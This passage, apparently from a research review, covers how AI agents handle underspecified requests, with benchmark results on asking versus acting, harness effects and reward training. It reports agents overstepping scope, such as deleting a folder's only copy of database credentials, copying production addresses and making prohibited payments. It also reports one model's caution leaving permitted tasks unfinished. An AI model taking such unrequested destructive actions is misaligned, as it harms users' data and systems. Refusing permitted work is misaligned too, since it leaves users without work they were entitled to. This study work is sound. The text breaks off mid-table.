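When the request named its target, agents succeeded safely in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest target, they succeeded safely in 8.6% of such runs and changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Agents still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was vaguest, compared with 70.9% when it was named. These rates imply that oversteps rose from about 23% of all runs to about 54%. Vagueness about the action reduced safe success less, from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which agents acted.

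An agent that has to guess which object "the old one" refers to will sometimes be wrong. If each vague phrase fitted three objects, picking one at random would be right a third of the time. The agents did much worse than that, perhaps because some changed several objects at once or used too broad a command. Even when the request named the target, nearly a third of actions were oversteps, so a missing target explains much of the damage but not all of it.

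In the paper's abstract, the share of runs that crossed a boundary is 55.8% to 67.8%, but according to the body, this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all scored runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The table gives both figures, along with how often each agent asked a question instead of acting.

| Model and harness | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs where it acted | Asked instead |
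|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |

Four of the five pairings overstepped at nearly the same rate when they acted. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, mainly because it acted often. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would rank it first. The pooled figures above also give it extra weight, so they make agents look somewhat more likely to act than the average pairing was.

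### Possible damage and the decision to act

Asking is more useful when a mistake would do more harm, so an agent that took this into account would act less often on a shared production system than on a contained test system. In UnderSpecBench, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained setting and in 64.0% when it described one where a mistake would spread. The difference was slightly larger for some pairings of model and software. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 47.1% of the more dangerous cases and 42.0% of the others, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode acted five percentage points less often in the more dangerous cases. DeepSeek-v4's behavior did not change.

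This is weaker evidence of recklessness than it seems. Ji and colleagues changed only the wording of the request, so an agent that inspected the container found the same files in both cases and may have discounted the warning. The versions that were vaguer about the intended action also hinted at a production system, so some of the agents' caution about danger may appear in the results as caution about vague wording.

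The damage from guessing did depend on the kind of task. Agents did more than necessary in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and in 77.2% on infrastructure, compared with 14% to 38% on tasks such as editing dependencies or closing issues. Changes to routing or storage limits easily affect more than the object the user had in mind, so a careful operator would be most likely to ask before making them.

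Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not always as the intended action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs when the action was clear, in 63.1% at the third level of vagueness and in only 49.6% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but when the action is vague, it has nothing specific to ask about.

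### Missing goals and unstated restrictions

That explanation does not fit every test. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents asked most often when the request had no goal. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting and setting directory permissions, and wrote six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, a total of 20,160 runs including those on complete requests. The table gives the results for incomplete requests in per cent.

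| Problem with the request | Asked a question | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Finished and kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2 | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8 | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing constraints | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

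With complete requests, the agents finished 77.0% of tasks and nearly always kept to the constraints. Completion rates were low when the goal was missing, partly because nobody replied to the agents' questions. An agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted could not finish the task, so its run counted as a failure even though asking was good behaviour.

Huang and colleagues estimate how much success would have risen if the agents' questions had been answered. They replace the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. Success would then rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing, because so few agents asked about them. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the reply supplies everything and that the agent uses it perfectly, whereas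 the agents in Ambig-SWE recovered only part of their lost performance after asking.

The score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues judged agents by constraints that the request did not mention. The complete version of their meeting task forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints drops this ban and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction breaks the hidden rule, and it has little reason to ask about the rule because it has no sign that one exists.

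Ambiguous constraints are a fairer test because the agent has evidence of a conflict that a question could resolve. In that version of the meeting task, the request still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but the descriptions of the restricted tools present them as part of submitting the result. Across all 48 tasks, agents given ambiguous constraints broke the intended rules in 53.4% of runs and asked a question in 5.8%. They seem more willing to ask what they should produce than what they are allowed to access, perhaps because they can finish the task even when a permission is unclear.

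### When the request does not say what is off limits

Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents infer these limits. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file that holds the only copy of a database's credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

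Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a block of text, headed "Scope of consent", that stated what the agent was allowed to do. With GLM-4.6 as the model, removing the block raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1%. The share rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. The abstract attributes the GLM-4.6 result to Claude Code without naming the model, which is not one of Anthropic's.

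All three models overstepped more without the block, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 17.1% for GLM-4.6 represents 13 of the 76 scenarios, which Qu and colleagues picked by hand. When they repeated the test without the block on another set of scenarios, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In a benchmark of 500 scenarios that also varied other features of the request and the files, stating the limits changed GLM-4.6's rate of overstepping by only 2.6 percentage points.

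Missing information about permission can matter even when the task is clear. *SNARE* (2026), which uses the same definition of an out-of-scope action, describes a run in which Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had to prepare a change to a database. The request did not mention the production credentials. The agent read the files it needed, then opened a separate settings file and copied the address of the production database into its work. A person might have asked first, but the agent could finish without asking.

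### The same model in different harnesses

Two of the models in UnderSpecBench ran in two harnesses each. Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI coding model, asked in 31.8% of runs in the company's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often ended with a plan or a trial run. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both OpenCode and Claude Code. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, which makes the option more prominent. They did not test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode or removing it from Codex, and the two harnesses may differ in other ways.

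The additional questions did not make Codex-5.1-mini safer. It overstepped in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, while its rate of safe successes was 9.8 percentage points lower in Codex. This may be because Codex made the model hold back more when the target was already clear. Its action rate was 13 points lower in Codex than in OpenCode when the request named the target, but only 8 points lower when the target was vaguest. Ji and colleagues recommend harnesses with a tool for asking questions, but these results suggest that such a tool would not by itself teach a model when to use it.

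AM-Bench gives a broader comparison because it tested every model in every harness. The table shows how often, in per cent, each pairing of model and harness asked a question, averaged over the six kinds of incomplete request.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 3.0 | 18.2 |
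| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 13.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Average | 10.7 | 9.5 | 26.6 | 8.5 | 13.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 3.0% of runs in OpenClaw and 47.3% in NullClaw. This gap may exaggerate the software's effect on asking, because the model may have had other problems in OpenClaw. Even when the request was complete, its success rate there was 35.4%, compared with 69% to 81% elsewhere. But DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 also asked about three times as often in NullClaw as in Codex, so the pattern does not depend on that one pairing.

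NullClaw accounts for nearly all of the variation between harnesses. Without it, the harness averages range only from 8.5% to 10.7%, while the model averages range from 5.8% to 14.0%. Models asked more with NullClaw than with the other harnesses, by about 6 percentage points when the request was complete and 17 points when something was missing, so many of the extra questions went to requests that needed them. Huang and colleagues ran NullClaw with its memory off and a limited set of permitted commands, but did not test whether these settings caused the extra questions.

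Harnesses also affect how often agents overstep. In the 500-scenario benchmark by Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an out-of-scope action in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. They ran two other models in all four harnesses, and Sonnet overstepped more often than both in Claude Code but less often than both in Codex CLI. A ranking of models by how often they overstep may therefore hold only for the harness in which they were tested.

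Qu and colleagues attribute the low rate in OpenHands to its policy of asking before it continues, whereas the other three harnesses let more actions through. They do not report how often the models themselves asked questions. OpenHands may have stopped actions that the model was ready to take, in which case the model's own judgement was no better there. This caution did not obviously keep agents from finishing their work. Agents in OpenHands finished 74.8% of tasks, the highest share of the four, though this figure leaves out runs that timed out. The automatic rules may also have flagged somewhat too many runs in every harness. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged ones turned out to be acceptable.

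### Instructions within the harness

Comparing whole harnesses cannot show which part of them matters. The clearest evidence about a single part concerns the written instructions. Ambig-SWE and LHAW both found that rewording these instructions could greatly change how often the same model asked questions, without a new tool or further training.

Developers also publish general policies on when their models should ask. OpenAI's emphasizes limiting side effects, so an agent that followed it would hesitate before changing a production system. Codex-5.1-mini showed little sign of this in UnderSpecBench. When the request described a more dangerous setting, the model acted 5.0 percentage points less often in OpenCode but 1.4 points more often in Codex. A written policy therefore does not reliably predict how a particular model behaves, though larger or newer models from the same company may follow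 it more closely.

### Different models in the same harness

Models still differ when the harness stays the same. In OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs, Codex-5.1-mini in 10.5% and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. For each of the two models that Ji and colleagues tested in both harnesses, switching harness changed the rate by less than the 36.6-point gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4.

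In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ten models in a single harness and hid facts that determined whether an action was allowed. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay $42,800, but the person who approved the payment may authorise only $30,000 at a time. With that limit hidden, the payment looks legitimate even though everything the agent can see is true. In half of the tests, the agent could get the hidden facts without interrupting anyone by calling an audit tool.

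Without the audit tool, GPT-6 Luna took a prohibited action at least once in 21.0% of the 300 tasks, while the small open model Qwen3-14B did so in 97.3%. With the tool, the rates fell to 3.0% and 94.0%. Qwen3-14B often acted before consulting the tool. Each task had several versions with different facts hidden, and a prohibited action in any version counted against the whole task, so these figures overstate how often an individual run went wrong. Without the tool, GPT-6 Luna took a prohibited action in an average of 7.9% of the versions.

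Qwen3-14B took prohibited actions in 77.3% of tasks even when it could see every fact, so missing information was only part of its problem. GPT-6 Luna's caution led it to leave many allowed tasks unfinished. With every fact visible, it completed 51.0% of them, compared with 92.0% for Qwen3-14B. A model can have a low rate of harm simply because it rarely acts, so a low rate does not prove that it has learned when to look something up.

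### What harness effects imply about training

DeepSeek V4 Pro asks for missing information in 3% of runs in one harness and 47% in another. The model's weights are the same in both, so training cannot explain the difference. A low rate of asking in a single harness is therefore poor evidence of what training did. Comparisons of commercial products are also poor evidence, because the products usually differ in both model and harness.

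Comparing models tested in different harnesses can be misleading, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that training on human feedback lowers a model's rate of asking questions from 40% to 30% in a harness that encourages them, and from 12% to 10% in one that does not. A researcher who tested the model before training in the second harness and after training in the first would see the rate rise from 12% to 30%. She would conclude that training made the model ask more, when it made the model ask less in both harnesses.

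Training may still be a cause even where the harness has a large effect, because training can shape how a model responds to its surroundings. NullClaw greatly increased asking by both DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 but had little effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked less in NullClaw than in OpenClaw. Since the harness was the same, the different responses must come from something about the models. A model that learned from tasks in which nobody replied might guess when its surroundings resemble those tasks, but ask when a harness makes it clear that someone is available.

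The results suggest that these models are able to stop and ask a question, since one does so in nearly half of its runs in one harness. If training is to blame for that model's silence in another harness, it more likely affected when the model asks than whether it can. Being able to ask does not mean that a model can tell which requests need a question. Codex-5.1-mini, for example, held back at the wrong times in its own harness.

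Differences between models in the same harness are better evidence that something in the models matters, but they do not show that human feedback is the cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4 come from different developers and differ in their pretraining data and demonstrations as well as their rewards. Comparing one model before and after training on human feedback could isolate the effect of that training, but researchers should do this in more than one harness, because the training might make the model ask fewer questions in one and make no difference in another.

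## Preference data and comparisons between training stages

Most comparisons of models before and after preference training use small open models that the researchers trained themselves or whose developers released a copy from each stage. Later studies followed the approach of *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), in which Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues studied common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. They counted three things that speakers do to build it. A clarification checks what the other person meant. A follow-up question asks for more about something the speaker already understands. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

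### Comparing models with people

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. Whenever it was the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turn, a language model received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then classified both the model's message and the one the person had sent.

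GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages and asked a follow-up question in 27.9%, compared with 0% and 10.8% for GPT-3.5. People rarely asked for clarification here, so a model could match them with very few clarifying questions. A supporter may also ask a follow-up question to keep someone talking, whereas a programmer's assistant asks about a branch because it needs the answer.

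Shaikh and colleagues also measured whether a model used each act at the same points as the person. They used Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. Two counsellors who independently wrote the next message scored between 29 and 48, so people differ a good deal over when to ask. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on clarifications was close to 0 in all three collections.

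### Before and after preference optimisation

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of demonstrations, and then applied DPO with comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also tested the Archangel models, versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preference data, some with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The table shows the percentage of emotional support messages that contained each act.

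| Speaker | Follow-up questions | Clarifications | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.87 | 3.05 | 12.89 |
| Mistral, supervised | 20.03 | 0.47 | 12.08 |
| Mistral, supervised then DPO | 15.99 | 0.93 | 19.11 |
| Llama, pretrained | 15.59 | 3.01 | 15.28 |
| Llama, supervised | 15.21 | 2.24 | 16.73 |
| Llama, supervised then DPO | 11.21 | 2.11 | 16.11 |
| Llama, supervised then PPO | 12.12 | 2.58 | 14.05 |

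The rate of follow-up questions fell by 20% to 26% in all three comparisons. Clarifications changed less consistently. In Mistral they doubled after DPO, but the change is within the margins of error. The 100 conversations contain at most about 1,100 supporter messages, so the rates correspond to roughly five clarifications before DPO and ten after. In Llama, clarifications fell slightly with DPO and rose with PPO. The second claim, that training on human feedback makes models ask less, therefore has some direct support for follow-up questions but not for clarifications.

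In their summary, Shaikh and colleagues overstate the results by writing that the acts became less frequent whatever the model or algorithm. Mistral's acknowledgements rose enough to increase the three acts' combined share of messages from 32.6% to 36.0%. The summary also gives an average fall of 7.0% after PPO, which combines falls of about 20% in follow-up questions and 16% in acknowledgements with a rise of about 15% in clarifications.

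Their evidence on timing is more consistent. They saved ten copies of Mistral during each stage. Agreement with people showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but declined during DPO for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. Comparing only the supervised and final models would exaggerate the decline, because DPO began from the supervised copy with the highest agreement, and some of that copy's lead was probably luck. The trend across the later copies doesn't depend on that choice. In the Llama models, agreement on clarifications fell from 14.4 to 5.2 with DPO and to 6.5 with PPO. So preference training may have made these models worse at judging when to ask, even where it did not make them ask less often.

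### Questions in the preference data

UltraFeedback may explain the drop in Mistral's follow-up questions. Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.77% of its preferred responses and 18.35% of its rejected ones. They also report 18.35% for the whole dataset, presumably by mistake, since that figure should lie between the other two.

Given these rates, when only one of the two responses contained a question, that response won at most about 43% of the time. The share would be about 43% if no pair had questions in both responses, and lower if some pairs did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 43% corresponds to a disadvantage of about 0.3 points, much less than the one-point gap in the earlier example of the programmer's branches.

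The labels in UltraFeedback come from a language model rather than people, so the count is evidence about AI feedback. It includes every kind of question, even offers such as "Would you like more detail?" and quiz questions that the user asked the model to write. Some responses with questions may also have lost for unrelated reasons, such as a factual error. The count therefore can't show that the labelling model rated responses lower for asking clarifying questions, let alone that human raters do.

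The demonstrations also contained few questions. Only 11.83% of UltraChat samples had a question anywhere in the assistant's responses. In the Llama models, supervised fine-tuning reduced clarifications from 3.01% to 2.24%, and DPO then reduced them further by a smaller amount. The difference is small and the table for these models has no margins of error, but it is what we would expect if a shortage of questions in demonstrations contributes to the problem.

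*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines four other preference datasets, most of them based on people's judgements. Expressions of doubt, such as "I think it's", appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. The raters apparently slightly preferred plain statements. This is only indirect evidence about asking questions, because someone who dislikes "I think it's" may still welcome a useful question.

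The same study compares three versions of GPT-3. The pretrained and supervised versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Few studies compare training stages in a commercial model, but these models date from before 2023 and the result concerns their tone.

### How reward models score doubt and questions

A reward model can turn a mild preference into a strong one. *Relying on the Unreliable* tests an open reward model trained on those four datasets. Plain openings to an answer scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening would beat a doubtful one more than 99% of the time, although the two were nearly level in the training data. However, the test used openings with no answer after them, and a reward model may score such fragments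 erratically.

Later tests used complete answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model it tested favoured responses that stated high confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding the same words to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking those answers over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

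No published study appears to have compared the scores that reward models give to clarifying questions and direct answers. The results on answers that express doubt are a poor substitute, because those responses still contain an answer for the reward model to assess. A clarifying question doesn't, so it might score even lower, or it might score higher if the reward model detects that the request is incomplete. The experiment would be easy to run on public reward models, using both complete and incomplete requests.

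The closest evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied why raters disagree. It used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses to mostly real user requests. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a hand-checked sample, an underspecified request contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

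These disagreements resemble the earlier example of ten raters who each had a particular branch in mind. Developers usually settle them by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on the resulting labels favoured one response about as decisively when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, originally left out pairs with strong disagreement. Leaving them out makes the labels more reliable, but may also remove some requests from which a reward model could learn that a question was needed.

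Zhang and colleagues had a language model, rather than people, rate responses to underspecified requests. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification. This fits the conjecture by Herlihy and colleagues that training on single responses encourages long answers covering many possibilities. But the two groups of responses may have differed in other ways, and a judge could reasonably prefer an answer that covers every reading if it is short enough.

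In six underspecified requests examined from another benchmark, WildBench, one of the models had replied with a question, and that reply lost in five. The sample is tiny, and the requests were chosen from those most likely to divide raters. Still, a developer who used such a judge to label preference data would probably teach a model to ask less, even if human users did not mind being asked.

### Abstention at each training stage

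*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of training stages that measures abstention. It combines 20 datasets of questions, many of which a model should not answer directly. Some lack necessary details, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A response counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses enough uncertainty, asks for clarification or answers several readings of the question.

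They tested Tülu 3, the open recipe described earlier, after each training stage. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model abstained on and its accuracy on the answerable ones.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters: abstained | 8 billion: accuracy | 70 billion parameters: abstained | 70 billion: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
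| DPO | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| Outcome rewards | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

DPO raised abstention by ten percentage points at both model sizes. This counts against the idea that preference training generally pushes models to answer no matter what. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that preference training makes models ask fewer questions, because a model could ask fewer and still abstain more by listing several answers or admitting doubt.

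Questions whose context lacked a necessary detail were an exception to these averages. Tülu's training made abstention on them less common, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations contained few requests of this kind. If so, a shortage of such examples, rather than raters' preferences, caused the decline.

The outcome rewards in Tülu's final stage reduced abstention by one or two points, a change too small to measure reliably with an automatic judge that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, outcome rewards almost eliminated "I don't know", which is much stronger evidence that such rewards can reduce abstention. The effect in Tülu may have been smaller because its outcome stage was short or because it followed preference training.

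### Reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger drop in abstention in models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions, while the Llama model it was built from abstained on 66%. Another reasoning model, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for the Qwen model it was built from.

Both of these models learned by imitating reasoning that a stronger model had written, not by training on outcome rewards. Outcome rewards may have shaped the stronger model, whose habits the smaller ones then learned from its demonstrations. OpenAI's o1, which did undergo reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, but those two models are not known to be successive stages of the same training.

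The reasoning often shows that the model detected the missing information. One question about how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving omits the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, then tried to guess it from the answer choices. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not say so.

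Newer models behave similarly. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Although all the models were told that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while four of the six ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning versions identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carried on.

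Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the difference, but not all of their pairs compare the same model before and after that training. For example, they compare DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is Meta's own assistant rather than an earlier stage of DeepSeek's model. Their results show that the pattern is common among open reasoning models, but the comparisons by Kirichenko and colleagues are better evidence that the extra training produced it.

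### What else changes between stages

Even a before-and-after comparison changes more than the objective. When Mistral moved from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, its training data also changed from UltraChat to UltraFeedback, which has different requests and responses. The fall in follow-up questions might come from the labels, the new responses or more training. To separate these causes, researchers could train a copy of the model on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, or train one after removing every pair in which only one response contains a question. If follow-up questions became just as rare with those pairs removed, the labellers' apparent dislike of questions could not be the main cause.

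The results for Mistral and Tülu also suggest that the content of the comparisons matters more than the use of preference data itself. Both models were trained with DPO, but Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions afterward, while Tülu abstained more. The measures differ, so the results do not strictly conflict, but a developer could presumably use the same algorithm to make a model ask more or less.

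No published study appears to compare the training stages of a frontier model from 2026. Outsiders cannot easily do this because it requires the copies of the model that its developer saves between stages. The models in this section are much smaller or older, and their training was simpler than the many rounds used for current commercial models. The comparisons covered chat responses, not agents with tools, and none was repeated in a second harness.

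## Experiments that change the reward

A cleaner test than comparing training stages is to train several copies of one model on the same requests, with the same user available to answer questions, and change only what earns a reward. If the reward affects how often and how well a model asks questions, the copies should behave differently.

Training a copy of the model on outcomes alone is the most informative way to test whether a reward for completion causes models to proceed despite missing information. The copy should ask fewer questions than the original model if the outcome reward suppresses questions, and about as many if the reward merely fails to encourage them. Most of the experiments below were designed to build a better assistant, and some did not include such a copy.

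### Rewarding a question for the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues tested double-turn preferences on factual questions, many of which have more than one accepted answer. They used the open models Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Gemma (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). GPT-4 wrote clarifying questions for about 8,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned each model to produce similar questions.

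Each fine-tuned model then wrote six candidate questions for each request in a new set. For every accepted answer to a request, a simulated user who wanted that answer replied to each question, and a second model used the reply to answer the request. A question's score was the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. DPO then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring questions.

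Other copies learned from the same candidates with different labels. One set of labels came from a public reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. Another set used the probability of the right answer after the user's reply, instead of whether the final answer was right. The table gives the answer F1 on 1,960 test questions. This score, from 0 to 100, compares the model's answers with those the users wanted.

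| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Supervised training on questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, probability of the right answer after the reply | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| DPO, share of users who got the right answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on the final answer beat those from the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The extra turn may not explain the whole difference, because the final-answer labels used the accepted answers to these same requests, whereas the reward model was a general one trained on AI feedback. Taking the reply into account was also not enough by itself, since the probability labels did this and still performed worse than the single-turn reward model on Llama 2.

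More importantly, every DPO copy in the table always asks a question, so the labels ranked questions against other questions. The result shows that labels based on later turns can pick out better questions, but it does not test the single-turn hypothesis's central idea that raters prefer an answer over a question.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask a question or answer immediately. For Llama 2, double-turn labels raised the average number of model turns from 1.12 to 1.56. A direct answer takes one turn and a question followed by an answer takes two, so the share of requests on which the model asked a question rose from about 12% to about 56%. The average number of turns rose from 1.40 to 1.57 for Llama 3 and from 1.43 to 1.61 for Gemma. Answer F1 improved by one to four points.

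The Llama 2 model was not much better than chance at choosing when to ask. Its choices matched annotators' labels of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same overall rate of asking. It did better at recognising clear requests that it could answer correctly, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random choice. There was no copy of this model trained on single-turn labels to compare it with, so the experiment could not show whether ordinary labels make a model ask less, which would have been a real test of the hypothesis.

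Asking helped even when a request had only one accepted answer, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that questions help models recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user knew the answer, and although the researchers threw out replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't offer such hints.

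### Paying for each useful question

The training experiment in HiL-Bench rewarded questions directly. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on tasks with three to five deliberate gaps. The reward for an attempt was

R = 0.3 × (questions that target a gap) − 0.1 × (other questions) + (gaps found / gaps in the task).

A question about a gap the agent has already resolved counts among the other questions. In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks four well-aimed questions earns 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. An agent that asks nothing earns 0, even if it finishes the task by guessing, because the reward has no term for passing.

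Elfeki and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested them on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. They report that the copies found more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and passed more tasks. Training didn't reward passing, but the higher pass rate is unsurprising because an agent can hardly pass these tasks without resolving every gap. With 30 tasks, however, one extra pass raises the rate by more than three percentage points.

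Training on one kind of task also improved asking on the other, though by less. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve on its own, not just rules about databases or code. A simpler possibility is that it learned to use the asking tool more readily. Every task was missing information, so the experiment did not test whether the trained model would also ask questions when it had everything it needed.

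The experiment also did not include a copy of the model trained only on whether it passed the tests. It therefore supports the claim that developers can train a model to ask, but does not show what effect the usual reward would have had.

### Rewarding the whole interaction

Rewarding individual questions requires a list of the information missing from each task, which developers rarely have. Some researchers reward the whole interaction instead. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, accounts for later turns of a conversation in its rewards. Sun, Zhou and colleagues, in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), say it also rewards efficient and engaging interaction. They object that most work of this kind ignores the effort users spend answering questions.

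Their own method, PPP, adds three rewards together:

R = R_task + R_questions + R_preferences.

R_task measures success at the task. R_questions depends on how much effort the agent's questions take to answer. It adds 0.05 if every question is easy to answer. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user cannot or will not answer, and 0.5 for each one that requires the user to do research. R_preferences depends on whether the agent follows the user's preferences about questions. For example, some simulated users want only multiple-choice questions, and others want no questions.

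Before comparing attempts, Sun and colleagues limit each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1. A fully successful attempt already scores 1, so the bonus for easy questions cannot raise it, but one burdensome question can lower it to 0.5. The main incentive to ask on a task with a clear right answer is therefore that the reply makes success more likely.

The researchers trained an open model with 36 billion parameters to find the functions in a program that need editing to fix a reported problem, and to do research using a fixed collection of web pages. A language model made most of the requests vague, and another played the user. With all three rewards, the trained model asked at least one question for 100% of vague coding requests, up from 50%, and for 85% of vague research requests, up from 51%. It asked much less often when the request was precise.

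The table compares copies trained with different parts of the reward, all on vague requests. The interaction score is the percentage of attempts that put little burden on the user. An attempt fails if any question was burdensome or unanswerable, or if the agent gave a wrong solution without asking.

| Rewards used | Coding: task score | Coding: interaction score | Research: task score | Research: interaction score |
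|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 37.6 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 25.5 | 39.6 |
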